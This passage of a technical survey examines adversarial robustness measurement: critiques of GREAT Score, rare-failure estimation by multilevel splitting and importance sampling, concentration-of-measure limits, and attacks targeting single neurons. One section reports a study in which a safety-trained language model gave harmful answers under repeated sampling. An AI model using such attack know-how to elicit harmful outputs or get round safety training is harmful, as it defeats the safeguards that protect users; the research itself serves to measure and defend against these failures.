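The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on systems whose internals are secret. Li and colleagues used it on six online services that classify faces by gender, and all six scored lower on faces with glasses than on faces without. On CIFAR-10 it was roughly 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack.

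They also proved that the sample average is within ε of the true average with probability 1 − α if the number of samples is at least

32e · ln(2/α)/ε².

For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this requires about 32,000 samples. The researchers used 500, for which the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.8. That is larger than any uncalibrated score they reported on CIFAR-10. The theorem's bound is looser than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent bounded values, limits the error to about 0.08 for 500 samples.

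### Whether the guarantee covers the network

The proof that the average itself is a valid lower bound has a gap, which the bound on sampling error doesn't address. The Gaussian noise in the proof is z, the generator's input, so Stein's lemma limits how fast the smoothed margin changes as z changes. But the proof applies this limit to changes in the generated image, which the lemma doesn't cover.

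A one-pixel example shows that the claim can be false. Suppose the generator returns 0.51 for class A and 0.49 for class B, and the classifier's confidences are sigmoid(1,000(x − 0.5)) for A and sigmoid(1,000(0.5 − x)) for B. The classifier gets both pictures right with a margin of 0.9999, so GREAT Score is 1.25. Each picture is 0.01 from the boundary, so the score is 125 times the true distance. The step in the proof also fails here. Lowering both pixel values by 0.02 makes the classifier misclassify the class A picture and halves the average margin, but under that step the average margin could fall by at most 0.016.

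The guarantee therefore covers a smoothed function of the generator's input, not the network. It also doesn't cover a classifier protected by randomized smoothing, because GREAT Score adds no noise to the images.

GREAT Score was below the average Carlini–Wagner distance for all 17 CIFAR-10 networks tested, but the experiments included only networks that AutoAttack could not defeat completely. An ordinary network is often very confident, so its score could come close to the maximum of 1.25 even though small perturbations fool it.

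The score also depends on the scale of the network's outputs, as gradient norms and Fisher information do. Li and colleagues used this dependence to calibrate the score. They tried four output layers and searched for the temperature, a number that rescales the outputs, at which the score's ranking best matched the ranking by Carlini–Wagner distance. The chosen layer raised one network's score from 0.124 to 1.116, but it doesn't change the order of the classes, so every adversarial example still works.

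Before calibration, the rank correlation between GREAT Score and RobustBench's robust accuracy was 0.66, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Calibration raised it to 0.90, but the calibrated score is no longer attack-independent, and the researchers tuned and tested it on the same 17 networks. The other three output layers gave correlations of 0.71, −0.25 and −0.50 at their best temperatures.

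The score is also limited to ℓ2, because Stein's lemma gives an ℓ2 bound, and even a valid ℓ2 radius would guarantee little in ℓ∞.

The generator can also cause error by missing part of the data. Suppose the local score is zero on a difficult tenth of real pictures and averages 0.5 on the rest. If the generator never produces pictures like that tenth, the estimated score is 0.5 instead of 0.45. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they come from the same incomplete distribution. The generated CIFAR-10 pictures seem to have been easier than real ones. GREAT Score was lower on 500 real test pictures than on generated ones for 15 of the 17 networks and the same for the other two, with an average drop of 14%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 5 to 14 percentage points higher on the generated pictures than on RobustBench's real ones.

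### Estimating very small failure probabilities

Running the network on random inputs and counting errors is a workable way to estimate the probability of common failures, but a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs will probably not appear in a million samples. To estimate the probability of such rare failures, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones (*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, 2018).

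The user chooses a distribution of inputs, such as uniform noise within an ℓ∞ limit around a picture, and a function s that is zero or positive when the network fails. For a classifier, s can be the best rival's score minus the original class's score. The method then works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs and find the value of s that only the top 10% reach. This is the first level.
2. Discard the other 90% and copy the survivors until there are 10,000 inputs again.
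3. Move each copy by a random walk that rejects any step below the current level, so that the copies spread out.
4. Set a new level at the top 10% and repeat until the level reaches zero.

The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each round. If five rounds each keep 10% of the inputs and 30% fail in a final round, the probability is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or 3 in a million. If no failure exists, the levels never reach zero, so the program stops when its estimate falls below a chosen threshold and returns zero.

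Webb and colleagues tested splitting on 500 safety properties of a small collision-detection network that could be verified exactly. Splitting found a failure for each of the 172 properties that could fail and returned zero for the other 328. Plain sampling missed eight of the rarest failures despite using 10 billion samples. Splitting typically took three seconds per property, while plain sampling took about three minutes. On larger image networks, including one with about two million parameters, the estimates from splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to check.

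The researchers also used the method to find a side effect of robust training. They trained an MNIST network to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 and measured its failure probability under larger random changes. Robustness to changes of up to 0.2 improved, but robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the data.

A positive estimate proves that a failure exists, because the program has found one, but an estimate of zero is only statistical evidence that failures are rarer than the threshold.

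### Rare outputs of language models

Language models need different methods because text consists of discrete tokens (words or parts of words). Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, fed random text to small models with one, two or four layers and estimated the probability that a particular token would receive the highest score. For each of eight kinds of random text, they chose up to 256 target tokens whose true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They calculated the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion samples, but allowed each method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

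Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change by weighting each success. If the output requires an input that normally appears once in a million draws, and the new distribution produces it once in ten, each success counts as 0.00001. One of Wu and Hilton's two versions uses gradients to adjust the probabilities at each position in the text separately. The other takes a random walk through whole texts, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter together.

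Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of an output without finding an input that produces it. Its main version records the model's final internal activations for about 65,000 random texts and splits each activation vector into two parts, one along a direction important for the target token and one containing the rest. It then treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. A simpler version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

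The table shows the average loss, where lower is better. The loss depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. A loss of 1.48, for example, means the estimate is either 3.8 times too low or about 11 times too high.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
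| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but it has to find examples of the failure, so it is close to an attack. Wu and Hilton point out that it cannot work for a model that computes a secure hash, a scrambled code of the input, because finding an input with a given hash is infeasible. The probability of getting that hash is still easy to estimate if one treats the hash as random. Recombining activations avoids the search but biases the estimates, because the two parts are not really independent. More samples improved the estimates only up to a point.

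The ranking of methods also depends on how their estimates are scored. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which would make the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the raw estimates on the same kind of test with a loss that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while recombined activations gave estimates that were too high.

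Parulekar and Liu also applied multilevel splitting to the model's activations. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, recombined activations did best because they tended to overestimate. Multilevel splitting on activations is also biased, because it samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, which may not match the real one.

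In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the input distribution and approximate the mean, spread and higher-order statistics of the activations one layer at a time, without sampling. The method's advantage over plain sampling grew as the event became rarer, but so far the results on rare events are for simple networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs.

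Other researchers keep the request the same and study the randomness in the model's answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a model with safety training, 313 harmful questions. It gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most probable next token, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 random attempts. To estimate the probability of a harmful answer, the researchers altered the model's activations to make such answers more common, then used importance sampling to correct for the change. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

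### Why a rare failure can be easy to find

None of these probabilities gives the distance to the nearest failure, but if the boundary is flat and the noise is Gaussian, the formula from randomized smoothing converts one to the other. With a standard deviation of σ, a failure probability of one in a thousand means the boundary is 3.1σ away, and one in a billion means 6.0σ. Making random failures a million times rarer therefore only about doubles the distance an attacker has to cover. For CIFAR-10, the noise vector typically has length 55σ, so an adversarial change of 6.0σ is about nine times shorter than the noise that almost never causes an error.

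The contrast is even greater in ℓ∞. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 equal weights and a boundary 4/255 away, half the usual limit. One step of the fast gradient sign method crosses the boundary every time. Uniform random noise of up to 8/255 per value crosses it with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, because the changes to different pixels mostly cancel out. Webb and colleagues' method would return zero for this classifier at the threshold they used in their MNIST training experiment, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹. They acknowledge that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more when there is an effective adversary, and that failures can occupy a region with zero probability.

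Someone attacking a language model also chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random. A specific sequence of 20 tokens from the 48,262-token vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's models has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴ if every token is equally likely, but an attacker who finds a sequence that works can send it every time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts how risks grow with the number of users' requests by fitting extreme-value distributions to a smaller set of requests. This relies on future requests resembling past ones, and an attacker can send requests that don't. Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a question, even without adversarial intent, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

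## Limits and measures computed from the data alone

Almost every ordinary input can lie close to one that a network misclassifies, even if random noise almost never causes an error. Several theorists have argued that this is unavoidable in high dimensions because it follows from how the inputs are spread out, not from any flaw in the network. If they are right, the data alone limit how robust any classifier can be.

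### The argument from concentration of measure

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every practical classifier makes some mistakes, so its error region, the set of all inputs it gets wrong, has a probability of at least some α, such as 1%.
2. The inputs come from a concentrated distribution, in which almost every point lies close to any region with probability α, regardless of the region's shape or position.
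3. Almost every input therefore has an error nearby.

The second premise holds in high dimensions but sounds implausible because it fails in three. On an ordinary globe, a polar cap that covers 1% of the surface begins at a latitude of 78°, far from most points. In n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 is typically about 1/√n in size, so when n is large, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. A cap covering 1% of the surface then begins about 2.33/√n above the equator, which is a latitude of 6° for n = 500 and 2.4° for n = 3,072. If the errors fill such a cap in 3,072 dimensions, a typical point is only about 0.04 from an error, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. By a theorem called the isoperimetric inequality, no other region of the same size lies farther from the rest of the sphere.

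In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed that for points on a unit sphere in n dimensions, a classifier with error rate α has an average distance to the nearest error of at most roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Doubling this bound requires the error rate to fall from 1% to about two in a million. The researchers trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but PGD still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18. If errors covered one ten-millionth of that sphere, their average distance would be at most about 0.23, whatever their shape. The bound applies only to networks that make some errors. A simpler network with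 unlimited training data learned to separate the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) extended the argument to any concentrated distribution. Expanding a region by ε means adding every point within ε of it. The quantity h(α, ε) is the smallest probability that a region can have after this expansion if its probability was at least α before. Any classifier with an error rate of at least α has a robust accuracy of at most 1 − h(α, ε). This upper bound is the intrinsic robustness of the data.

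Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the first premise. They considered a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube of possible pictures. The share of that class's pictures that are both correctly classified and safe from ℓ2 changes of length ε is at most

U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class, which is 1 if its pictures are spread evenly over the cube. With U = 1, a change of length 2 is enough for all but about three pictures in 10 million, although the diagonal of a 3,072-dimensional cube is 55. But suppose each value in the class's pictures covers only half of the brightness range. Then U is at least 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem guarantees nothing for changes shorter than about 26. The argument therefore depends on how spread out real pictures are.

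### Searching for the region that expands least

Nobody knows the exact distribution of real pictures, and no program can try every error region. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) dealt with both problems by using a sample of pictures and searching only among simple regions. For ℓ∞ limits, each candidate region is everything outside a set of boxes. Their program ranks the training pictures by the distance to their 50th-nearest neighbour, groups the most densely packed ones into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. Expanding the error region by ε moves its edge into every box by ε, so the region gains few pictures if few lie just inside the sides of the boxes. The program varies the share of pictures it clusters and, among the regions with a probability of at least α, picks the one that gains the fewest pictures when expanded.

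The researchers then measured the region on separate test images. They proved that the best region made from boxes approaches the true optimum as the numbers of boxes and images grow together. However, clustering may not find the best boxes.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary. The distance to such a boundary has an exact formula, the same one as for a linear classifier. Their program searches for directions in which the pictures vary a lot compared with how far an attacker can move them. Suppose the error region is the brightest 5% of pictures. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 raises a picture's average brightness by at most 8/255, so only pictures just below the cutoff can be pushed into it.

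For some Gaussian distributions, half-spaces are provably the regions whose probability grows least when they are expanded, so the methods could be checked against an exact answer. In one test with 784 dimensions, expanding a region with a probability of 5% had to raise its probability to at least 25.95%. The half-space method found a region that reached 26.37%, while the box method's region reached 89.75%.

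The table compares both methods with the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. The figures for the regions are their probabilities before and after expansion.

| Network or region | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' networks | 1.20% | 10.70% | 12.70% | 52.96% |
| Boxes, similar error rate | 1.35% | 8.28% | 14.22% | 29.21% |
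| Boxes, best error rates of the time | 1.15% | 7.24% | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| Half-spaces, best error rates of the time | 1.25% | 1.75% | 5.22% | 6.28% |

On MNIST, the first estimates put the network close to the limit on robustness, which suggested that concentration explained most of its vulnerability. The estimates using half-spaces did not support this. A region found by search gives only a lower bound on the highest robustness the data allow, so a better search can widen the gap between that bound and the network's robustness but cannot narrow it. On CIFAR-10, allowing perturbations enlarges the half-space region by about one percentage point, whereas attacks raised the network's error rate by 40 points.

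Concentration alone therefore does not explain why these networks are vulnerable. The arrangement of errors matters more than their number, because a compact error region is close to few correctly classified pictures, while the errors of real networks are scattered among such pictures. However, the search only assumes a classifier that is right everywhere outside the chosen region and does not produce one. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that learning such a classifier may be very difficult or even infeasible.

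### Taking the labels into account

The least-expanding region can also be an implausible place for a classifier to fail. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, give the example of two Gaussian clusters, one per class. The least-expanding region lies on the far side of one cluster, away from the other class, where even a simple classifier would be right. Concentration is computed without labels, so the estimate stays the same however they are assigned.

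They restricted the search to regions where mistakes are more plausible, using a dataset in which many people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test picture. A picture's label uncertainty is

1 − (share choosing the official label) + (largest share choosing any other label).

If 60% of people choose the official label "cat" and 30% choose "dog", the uncertainty is 0.7. The average uncertainty was below 0.1 over all test pictures, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for the pictures that leading robust networks got wrong. Zhang and Evans therefore considered only regions with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For classifiers that misclassify at least 8% of unaltered pictures, this lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from about 90% to 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%. The 82% limit is more realistic, but it no longer comes from the data alone, because the 0.17 threshold is based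 on the mistakes of existing networks.

Zhang and Evans suggest that uncertain pictures may explain vulnerability more fundamentally than concentration does. But in their own test, the most uncertain pictures directly accounted for only a small part of the failures. When one network abstained on the 2% of pictures with the highest uncertainty, its robust accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%. Most of those pictures had been failures, but the network had failed on about 40% of all pictures.

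*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) has since raised robust accuracy to a record 73.71%. It also found that people failed to classify many of the attacked images that its best network misclassified, so some of the remaining gap may come from attacks that corrupt the image itself. This matters for the estimates above too, because they assume that changes within the threat model never alter the correct answer.

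### Why higher resolution still makes attacks easier

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. They call such data "concentrated", which is almost the opposite of the meaning used so far. Others call such data "localized". Localization doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could occupy the same small set, but one does exist if the classes' sets are far enough apart.

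In one example, Pal and colleagues place a class inside a small cap of radius 0.1 on a high-dimensional sphere. They make every distance from the centre equally likely, so only a tenth of the class lies within 0.01 of the rim. If the class filled the cap evenly, nearly all of its points would lie close to the rim, and a tiny change would push them out. With Pal and colleagues' distribution, a flat boundary around the cap is robust for most points. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not apply because the density at the centre is infinite.

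Real pictures seem to be localized. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes and found that the volume occupied by each class falls exponentially as the number of pixels rises. That should make robust classification more feasible at high resolution, but in their tests on many kinds of network, attacks became easier as resolution rose. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

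An experiment by Shafahi and colleagues suggests that the greater vulnerability on larger images comes from the networks rather than the data, at least for one kind of enlargement. They enlarged MNIST digits by copying pixels, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did with CIFAR-10, and ordinarily trained networks again became easier to fool. But they also proved that this enlargement leaves the fundamental limit unchanged relative to the size of the picture. If every classifier can be fooled by an ℓ2 change of a given length on the original digits, that length exactly doubles on digits twice as wide, as does the ℓ2 length of the picture itself. After adversarial training, the change needed to fool the networks grew with the size of the picture, as the theorem predicts.

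Dimension also cannot explain why CIFAR-10 is harder to defend than MNIST. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits to 3,136 pixels, close to CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, and still found CIFAR-10 networks far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of images within each CIFAR-10 class, which spreads the class out and lowers the limit on robustness. The half-space estimates cast doubt on that explanation, because they put the CIFAR-10 limit far above the robustness that networks achieve.

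### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Concentration describes a whole dataset, but some pictures are easier to attack than others. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly the number of neighbouring data points grows with distance from a single input. If the data lie on a flat sheet, doubling the distance multiplies the number of neighbours by 2², so the LID is 2. In a solid block, the factor is 2³ and the LID is 3. Formally, LID is the limit of this growth rate as the distance approaches zero. A picture with 3,072 values can have an LID far below 3,072, because adjacent pixels usually vary together.

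The claimed link between local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and vulnerability comes from similarity search. If the LID is m, the number of neighbours grows as the distance to the power m, so the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour grows as k to the power 1/m. To turn the 100th-nearest item into the nearest, an attacker must move it 90% of the way to the query when the LID is 2, but only 4.5% when the LID is 100. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (2020) refines an earlier result by Laurent Amsaleg and colleagues and derives the full distribution of this fraction. As the LID rises, the fraction becomes smaller on average and varies less.

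This result is about rankings and doesn't carry over directly to classifiers. If all of a picture's nearest neighbours are cats, reordering them does not change the predicted class, however high the LID. Like concentration, LID does not depend on the labels. It also cannot account for the enlarged digits, because enlarging an image by copying pixels multiplies all distances by the same factor and leaves the LID unchanged.

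*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) instead uses LID to detect inputs that an attacker has already altered. Shafahi and colleagues list this detector among the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

### Object Texture Intensity

*OTI* (January 2026) proposes a simpler measure for single pictures, based on the observation that pictures with small objects or faint textures were easier to attack. To combine the two properties into one score, called Object Texture Intensity, a program first marks which pixels belong to the main object. The Sobel operator, a standard edge filter, then measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel. Finally, the program adds up the absolute values inside the object and divides by the total number of values in the picture. An object with an average texture of 0.1 scores 0.04 if it fills 40% of the picture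 and 0.01 if it fills 10%. A lower score means that the picture should be easier to attack.

The score's developers suggest that pictures of small or faint objects should lie closer to the decision boundary because such objects are harder to classify. They also suggest that strong texture in an object may help the picture withstand adversarial changes, which consist largely of fine detail. Neither explanation gives a formula for the distance to the boundary, so the score can only rank pictures.

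The ranking was tested on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using adversarial examples created on one network with an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255 and tried on eight others. The average attack success rate was 13.39 percentage points higher for the 10% of images with the lowest scores than for randomly chosen images. The difference was 12.24 points against adversarially trained networks, and 6.79 points when the attack had to produce a particular wrong class with a limit of 16/255. Object size alone predicted success better than texture alone in most cases, and the combined score did better than either. The measure also worked on 200 medical images in which networks had to outline intestinal polyps.

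These gains may overstate how well the score predicts vulnerability to attacks. The success rate counts every picture that the target network misclassifies after the attack, including those it would have misclassified without it. Since small, faint objects are harder to recognise, some of the gains may come from ordinary errors. A fairer test would include only pictures that the target network classifies correctly before the attack.

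The label "model-free" also needs qualification. The score doesn't use the network under attack, but the developers used another neural network to find the objects in ImageNet pictures. A picture's score is the same for every classifier, so it cannot distinguish a robust network from an ordinary one. The score also doesn't reflect which classes look alike, so a large, sharply textured dog gets a high score even if a slight change would make a network mistake it for another breed. The developers acknowledge that the measure works only for images and leave similar measures for sound and text to future work.

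## The sensitivity of single units

If the data do not force networks to be as vulnerable as they are, at least part of the cause must be what the networks have learned. One way to look for this cause is to examine a network's units, each of which computes one value between the input and the class scores. In *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, Suri and Evans (2020) proposed measuring how much a single unit's output must change before the prediction changes.

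### The definition and its formula

The neuron sensitivity of a unit, written Δ, is the smallest change to the unit's output that alters the prediction for a given input, while the other units in the same layer keep their values. A low Δ means the unit is sensitive. The definition does not involve an attack or a threat model.

In the last hidden layer, Δ follows directly from the weights. Let W[i, k] be the weight from unit i to the score of class k, let y be the predicted class, and let m be its margin over a rival class j. Adding δ to the unit's output raises each class's score by δ times the weight for that class, so the margin becomes

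m − δ(W[i, j] − W[i, y]).

It reaches zero when

δ = m/(W[i, j] − W[i, y]).

Δ is the smallest absolute value of this ratio across all rival classes. This is the linear classifier's distance formula for an attacker who can change only one coordinate.

With a margin of 2, a unit whose two weights differ by 0.5 has a Δ of 4, and a unit whose weights differ by 0.1 has a Δ of 20. As in input space, the runner-up may not be the class reached by the smallest change. If a third class trails the top class by 3 and the less sensitive unit's weights for those two classes differ by 1, that unit's Δ is 3 instead of 20.

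A negative ratio means the unit's output has to fall. A ReLU unit's output cannot go below zero, so an output of 1.5 cannot fall by 4. If no possible output alters the prediction, Δ is infinite.

Earlier layers have no such formula, because a change there passes through more ReLUs before it reaches the scores. A program could still vary one unit's output and find the first point where the prediction changes. Suri and Evans computed Δ only for the last hidden layer.

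### Changing Δ without changing the network's predictions

Multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant does not affect Δ, because the margin and the weight differences change by the same factor. This is an advantage over the loss gradient and Fisher information. But Δ does depend on the scale of the unit itself. Multiplying a unit's output by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes neither the network's scores nor its adversarial examples. Yet a weight difference of 0.5 becomes 0.05, so Δ rises from 4 to 40 and the unit looks ten times less sensitive.

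Dividing Δ by the standard deviation of the unit's output removes this problem. If the standard deviation is 8, a Δ of 4 gives a ratio of one half. After the rescaling, Δ is 40 and the standard deviation is 80, so the ratio is still one half.

The code that Suri (2020) published ranks units by (Δ − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's output. Rescaling a unit doesn't affect this score either. However, subtracting the mean makes sense for an output, and Δ is a change in output. For example, a unit with μ = 3, σ = 1 and Δ = 4 scores 1, while a unit with μ = 0.5, σ = 1 and Δ = 2 scores 1.5. The code therefore ranks the first unit as more sensitive, although its output has to change by twice as much.

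No such correction helps when a network contains copies of a unit. Replacing one unit with two identical ones, each with outgoing weights half as large, leaves the scores unchanged but doubles Δ. The network is no more robust, because any change to the input affects both copies' activations equally.

The same thing happens on a larger scale when many different units respond to an input change together. For one rival class, let Lᵢ be the Lipschitz constant of unit i. An input change of length r then moves the unit by at most Lᵢr, which uses up at most a share Lᵢr/Δᵢ of the margin. Adding up these shares shows that the rival cannot overtake the predicted class if

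r < 1/Σ(Lᵢ/Δᵢ).

If only one unit affects the margin, with a Δ of 4 and an Lᵢ of 1, the certified radius is 4. If 512 units each have a Δ of 20 and an Lᵢ of 1, the radius is only 0.039. Each unit in the larger network is less sensitive than the single unit, but the certified radius is about 100 times smaller. When all 512 units respond to the same change in the input, the true distance to the boundary is just as short.

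### Attacks that target one unit

Suri and Evans designed an attack around a single unit to find out whether low values of Δ help an attacker. The attack adds Δ to the unit's output and records the resulting scores as a target. It then searches for a permitted change to the picture that brings the network's real scores as close as possible to that target. The multi-unit version tries each of the most sensitive units separately, rather than combining them into a single target, and succeeds if any attempt does.

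The table shows the share of inputs on which each attack succeeded, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. PGD used 100 steps and 20 restarts. The CIFAR-10 networks are VGG-19s and the ImageNet networks are ResNet-50s.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | 1 unit | 4 units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 93.0% | 99.9% | 34.1% | 74.9% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained in ℓ2 | 86.7% | 71.2% | 13.3% | 38.4% | 66.7% |
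| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained in ℓ∞ | 78.3% | 50.7% | 15.7% | 33.2% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for low sensitivity | 92.9% | 49.5% | 27.4% | 56.9% | 66.9% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.1% | 99.9% | 98.1% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained in ℓ2 | 57.9% | 66.5% | 34.9% | 48.1% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained in ℓ∞ | 62.4% | 62.3% | 31.9% | 44.4% | 48.6% |

On the standard ImageNet network, targeting one unit worked almost as well as PGD. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, matching PGD took 16 attempts. The number of classes may explain part of this difference, since an ImageNet picture has 999 possible wrong answers and the attack succeeds if it produces any of them.

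The figures contain some noise. An attack that tries more units should never do worse, but for one ImageNet network under an ℓ2 limit, the success rate fell from 48.1% with four units to 46.0% with eight.

These results show that an objective built around one unit can guide an attack nearly as well as the full loss, but they do not show that one unit caused the errors. Suri's code counts an attack as successful if the prediction changes, whether or not the unit reached its target. It also compares the whole last hidden layer with the target values and merely gives the chosen unit extra weight, so the other units can change too. Suri and Evans observed successful attacks even for units whose outputs hardly vary across the dataset, though they thought it unlikely that any input could move such a unit by Δ.

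Within a single network, Δ had some predictive value. For both adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the success rate fell as Δ rose across roughly the first 400 of the 512 units, then showed no clear pattern. Δ was much less informative for comparing robustness between networks. The standard and adversarially trained networks had similar distributions of Δ, even though PGD succeeded on 99.9% of inputs for the standard network and 50.7% for the one trained in ℓ∞.

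Later work supports targeting individual units. *NAT* (2025) trained image generators to disrupt individual units instead of a whole layer's output, and tested the resulting examples on 41 ImageNet networks. On networks other than the one used in training, its success rates exceeded those of earlier methods by more than 14%. This transfer suggests that different networks learn similar vulnerable units, but it does not show whether those units have a low Δ.

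### Pruning the sensitive units

If a few sensitive units made a network vulnerable, removing them should make it more robust. Suri and Evans found that no amount of pruning improved robustness while keeping the network usable. Pruning the most sensitive 20% of units, those with the lowest average Δ, reduced accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. Removing nearly half of the units, starting with the least sensitive, had almost no effect on accuracy or robustness.

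The formula for Δ helps to explain this. A unit in the last hidden layer has a low Δ when its weights differ strongly between classes, and the network relies on such units to tell the classes apart. Pruning them also shrinks the margins on ordinary pictures, so a smaller perturbation is enough to change the prediction. Suri and Evans thought this result conflicted with the theory that networks are vulnerable because they use features that are useful but not robust, because under that theory removing the sensitive units should have helped.

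Anyone repeating the test has to correct the published pruning script first. The script converts the user's choice of units into a true-or-false value and then checks that value against a list of words, so it stops with an error whichever option the user selects.

### Training for low sensitivity

Suri and Evans then tried to make the units less sensitive during training. When they penalised low values of Δ directly, training tended to reduce the penalty by inflating the network's scores or shrinking its weights, so they replaced it with two simpler terms. One penalises large differences between a unit's weights for different classes, and the other penalises large contributions by any single unit to the predicted class's lead, relative to the whole lead.

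The replacement has a similar loophole. Multiplying every output of the last hidden layer by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 makes both terms ten times smaller without changing any score. Training may not produce this rescaling, but a low penalty does not prove that a network is robust.

The initial results looked impressive. The network kept 92.9% accuracy on unaltered pictures, against 93.0% for the standard network, and training took hardly any extra time. PGD succeeded on 49.5% of inputs under the ℓ∞ limit, slightly fewer than for the network adversarially trained against such changes. Suri and Evans therefore described their network as more robust than the adversarially trained one, although they acknowledged that it fell short of the best defences.

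The paper's own sixteen-unit attack contradicts that comparison. On the network trained for low sensitivity, it succeeded on 66.9% of inputs, 17 points more than PGD. On the adversarially trained network it succeeded on 47.9%, less than PGD's 50.7%. Judged by the stronger attack on each, the network trained for low sensitivity was clearly more vulnerable. Under the ℓ2 limit, PGD again did worse than the sixteen-unit attack, at 40.8% against 45.5%.

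PGD works with the full loss and had 20 restarts, so an attack with a narrower objective should not beat it by so much if the gradients are informative. Gradient masking is the most likely explanation. For example, the network could have very large scores, which would make the usual loss nearly flat but would not affect an attack on the last hidden layer. Suri and Evans also found that adversarial examples made on a standard network often fooled this one, which fits with masking because transferred examples do not use the target network's gradients.

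The network contains no rounding or other step that obviously blocks gradients, but it could still be masking them. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2025) describes fully differentiable networks that resisted two of AutoAttack's gradient-based components, and attributes this to gradient masking. No one seems to have published a test of the low-sensitivity network with AutoAttack or any other later attack, so its robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit is known only to be at most about a third.

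Nearly all of this network's units had a high Δ, so it ranks far above the network adversarially trained in ℓ∞ by this measure, but it ranks below that network under the strongest attacks, with either an ℓ∞ or an ℓ2 limit. Almost all its units were also active, whereas adversarial training had switched many units off. Spreading influence over more units raises each unit's Δ, but it also lets an attacker move more units at once, as in the example with 512 units.

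### Other definitions of a sensitive unit

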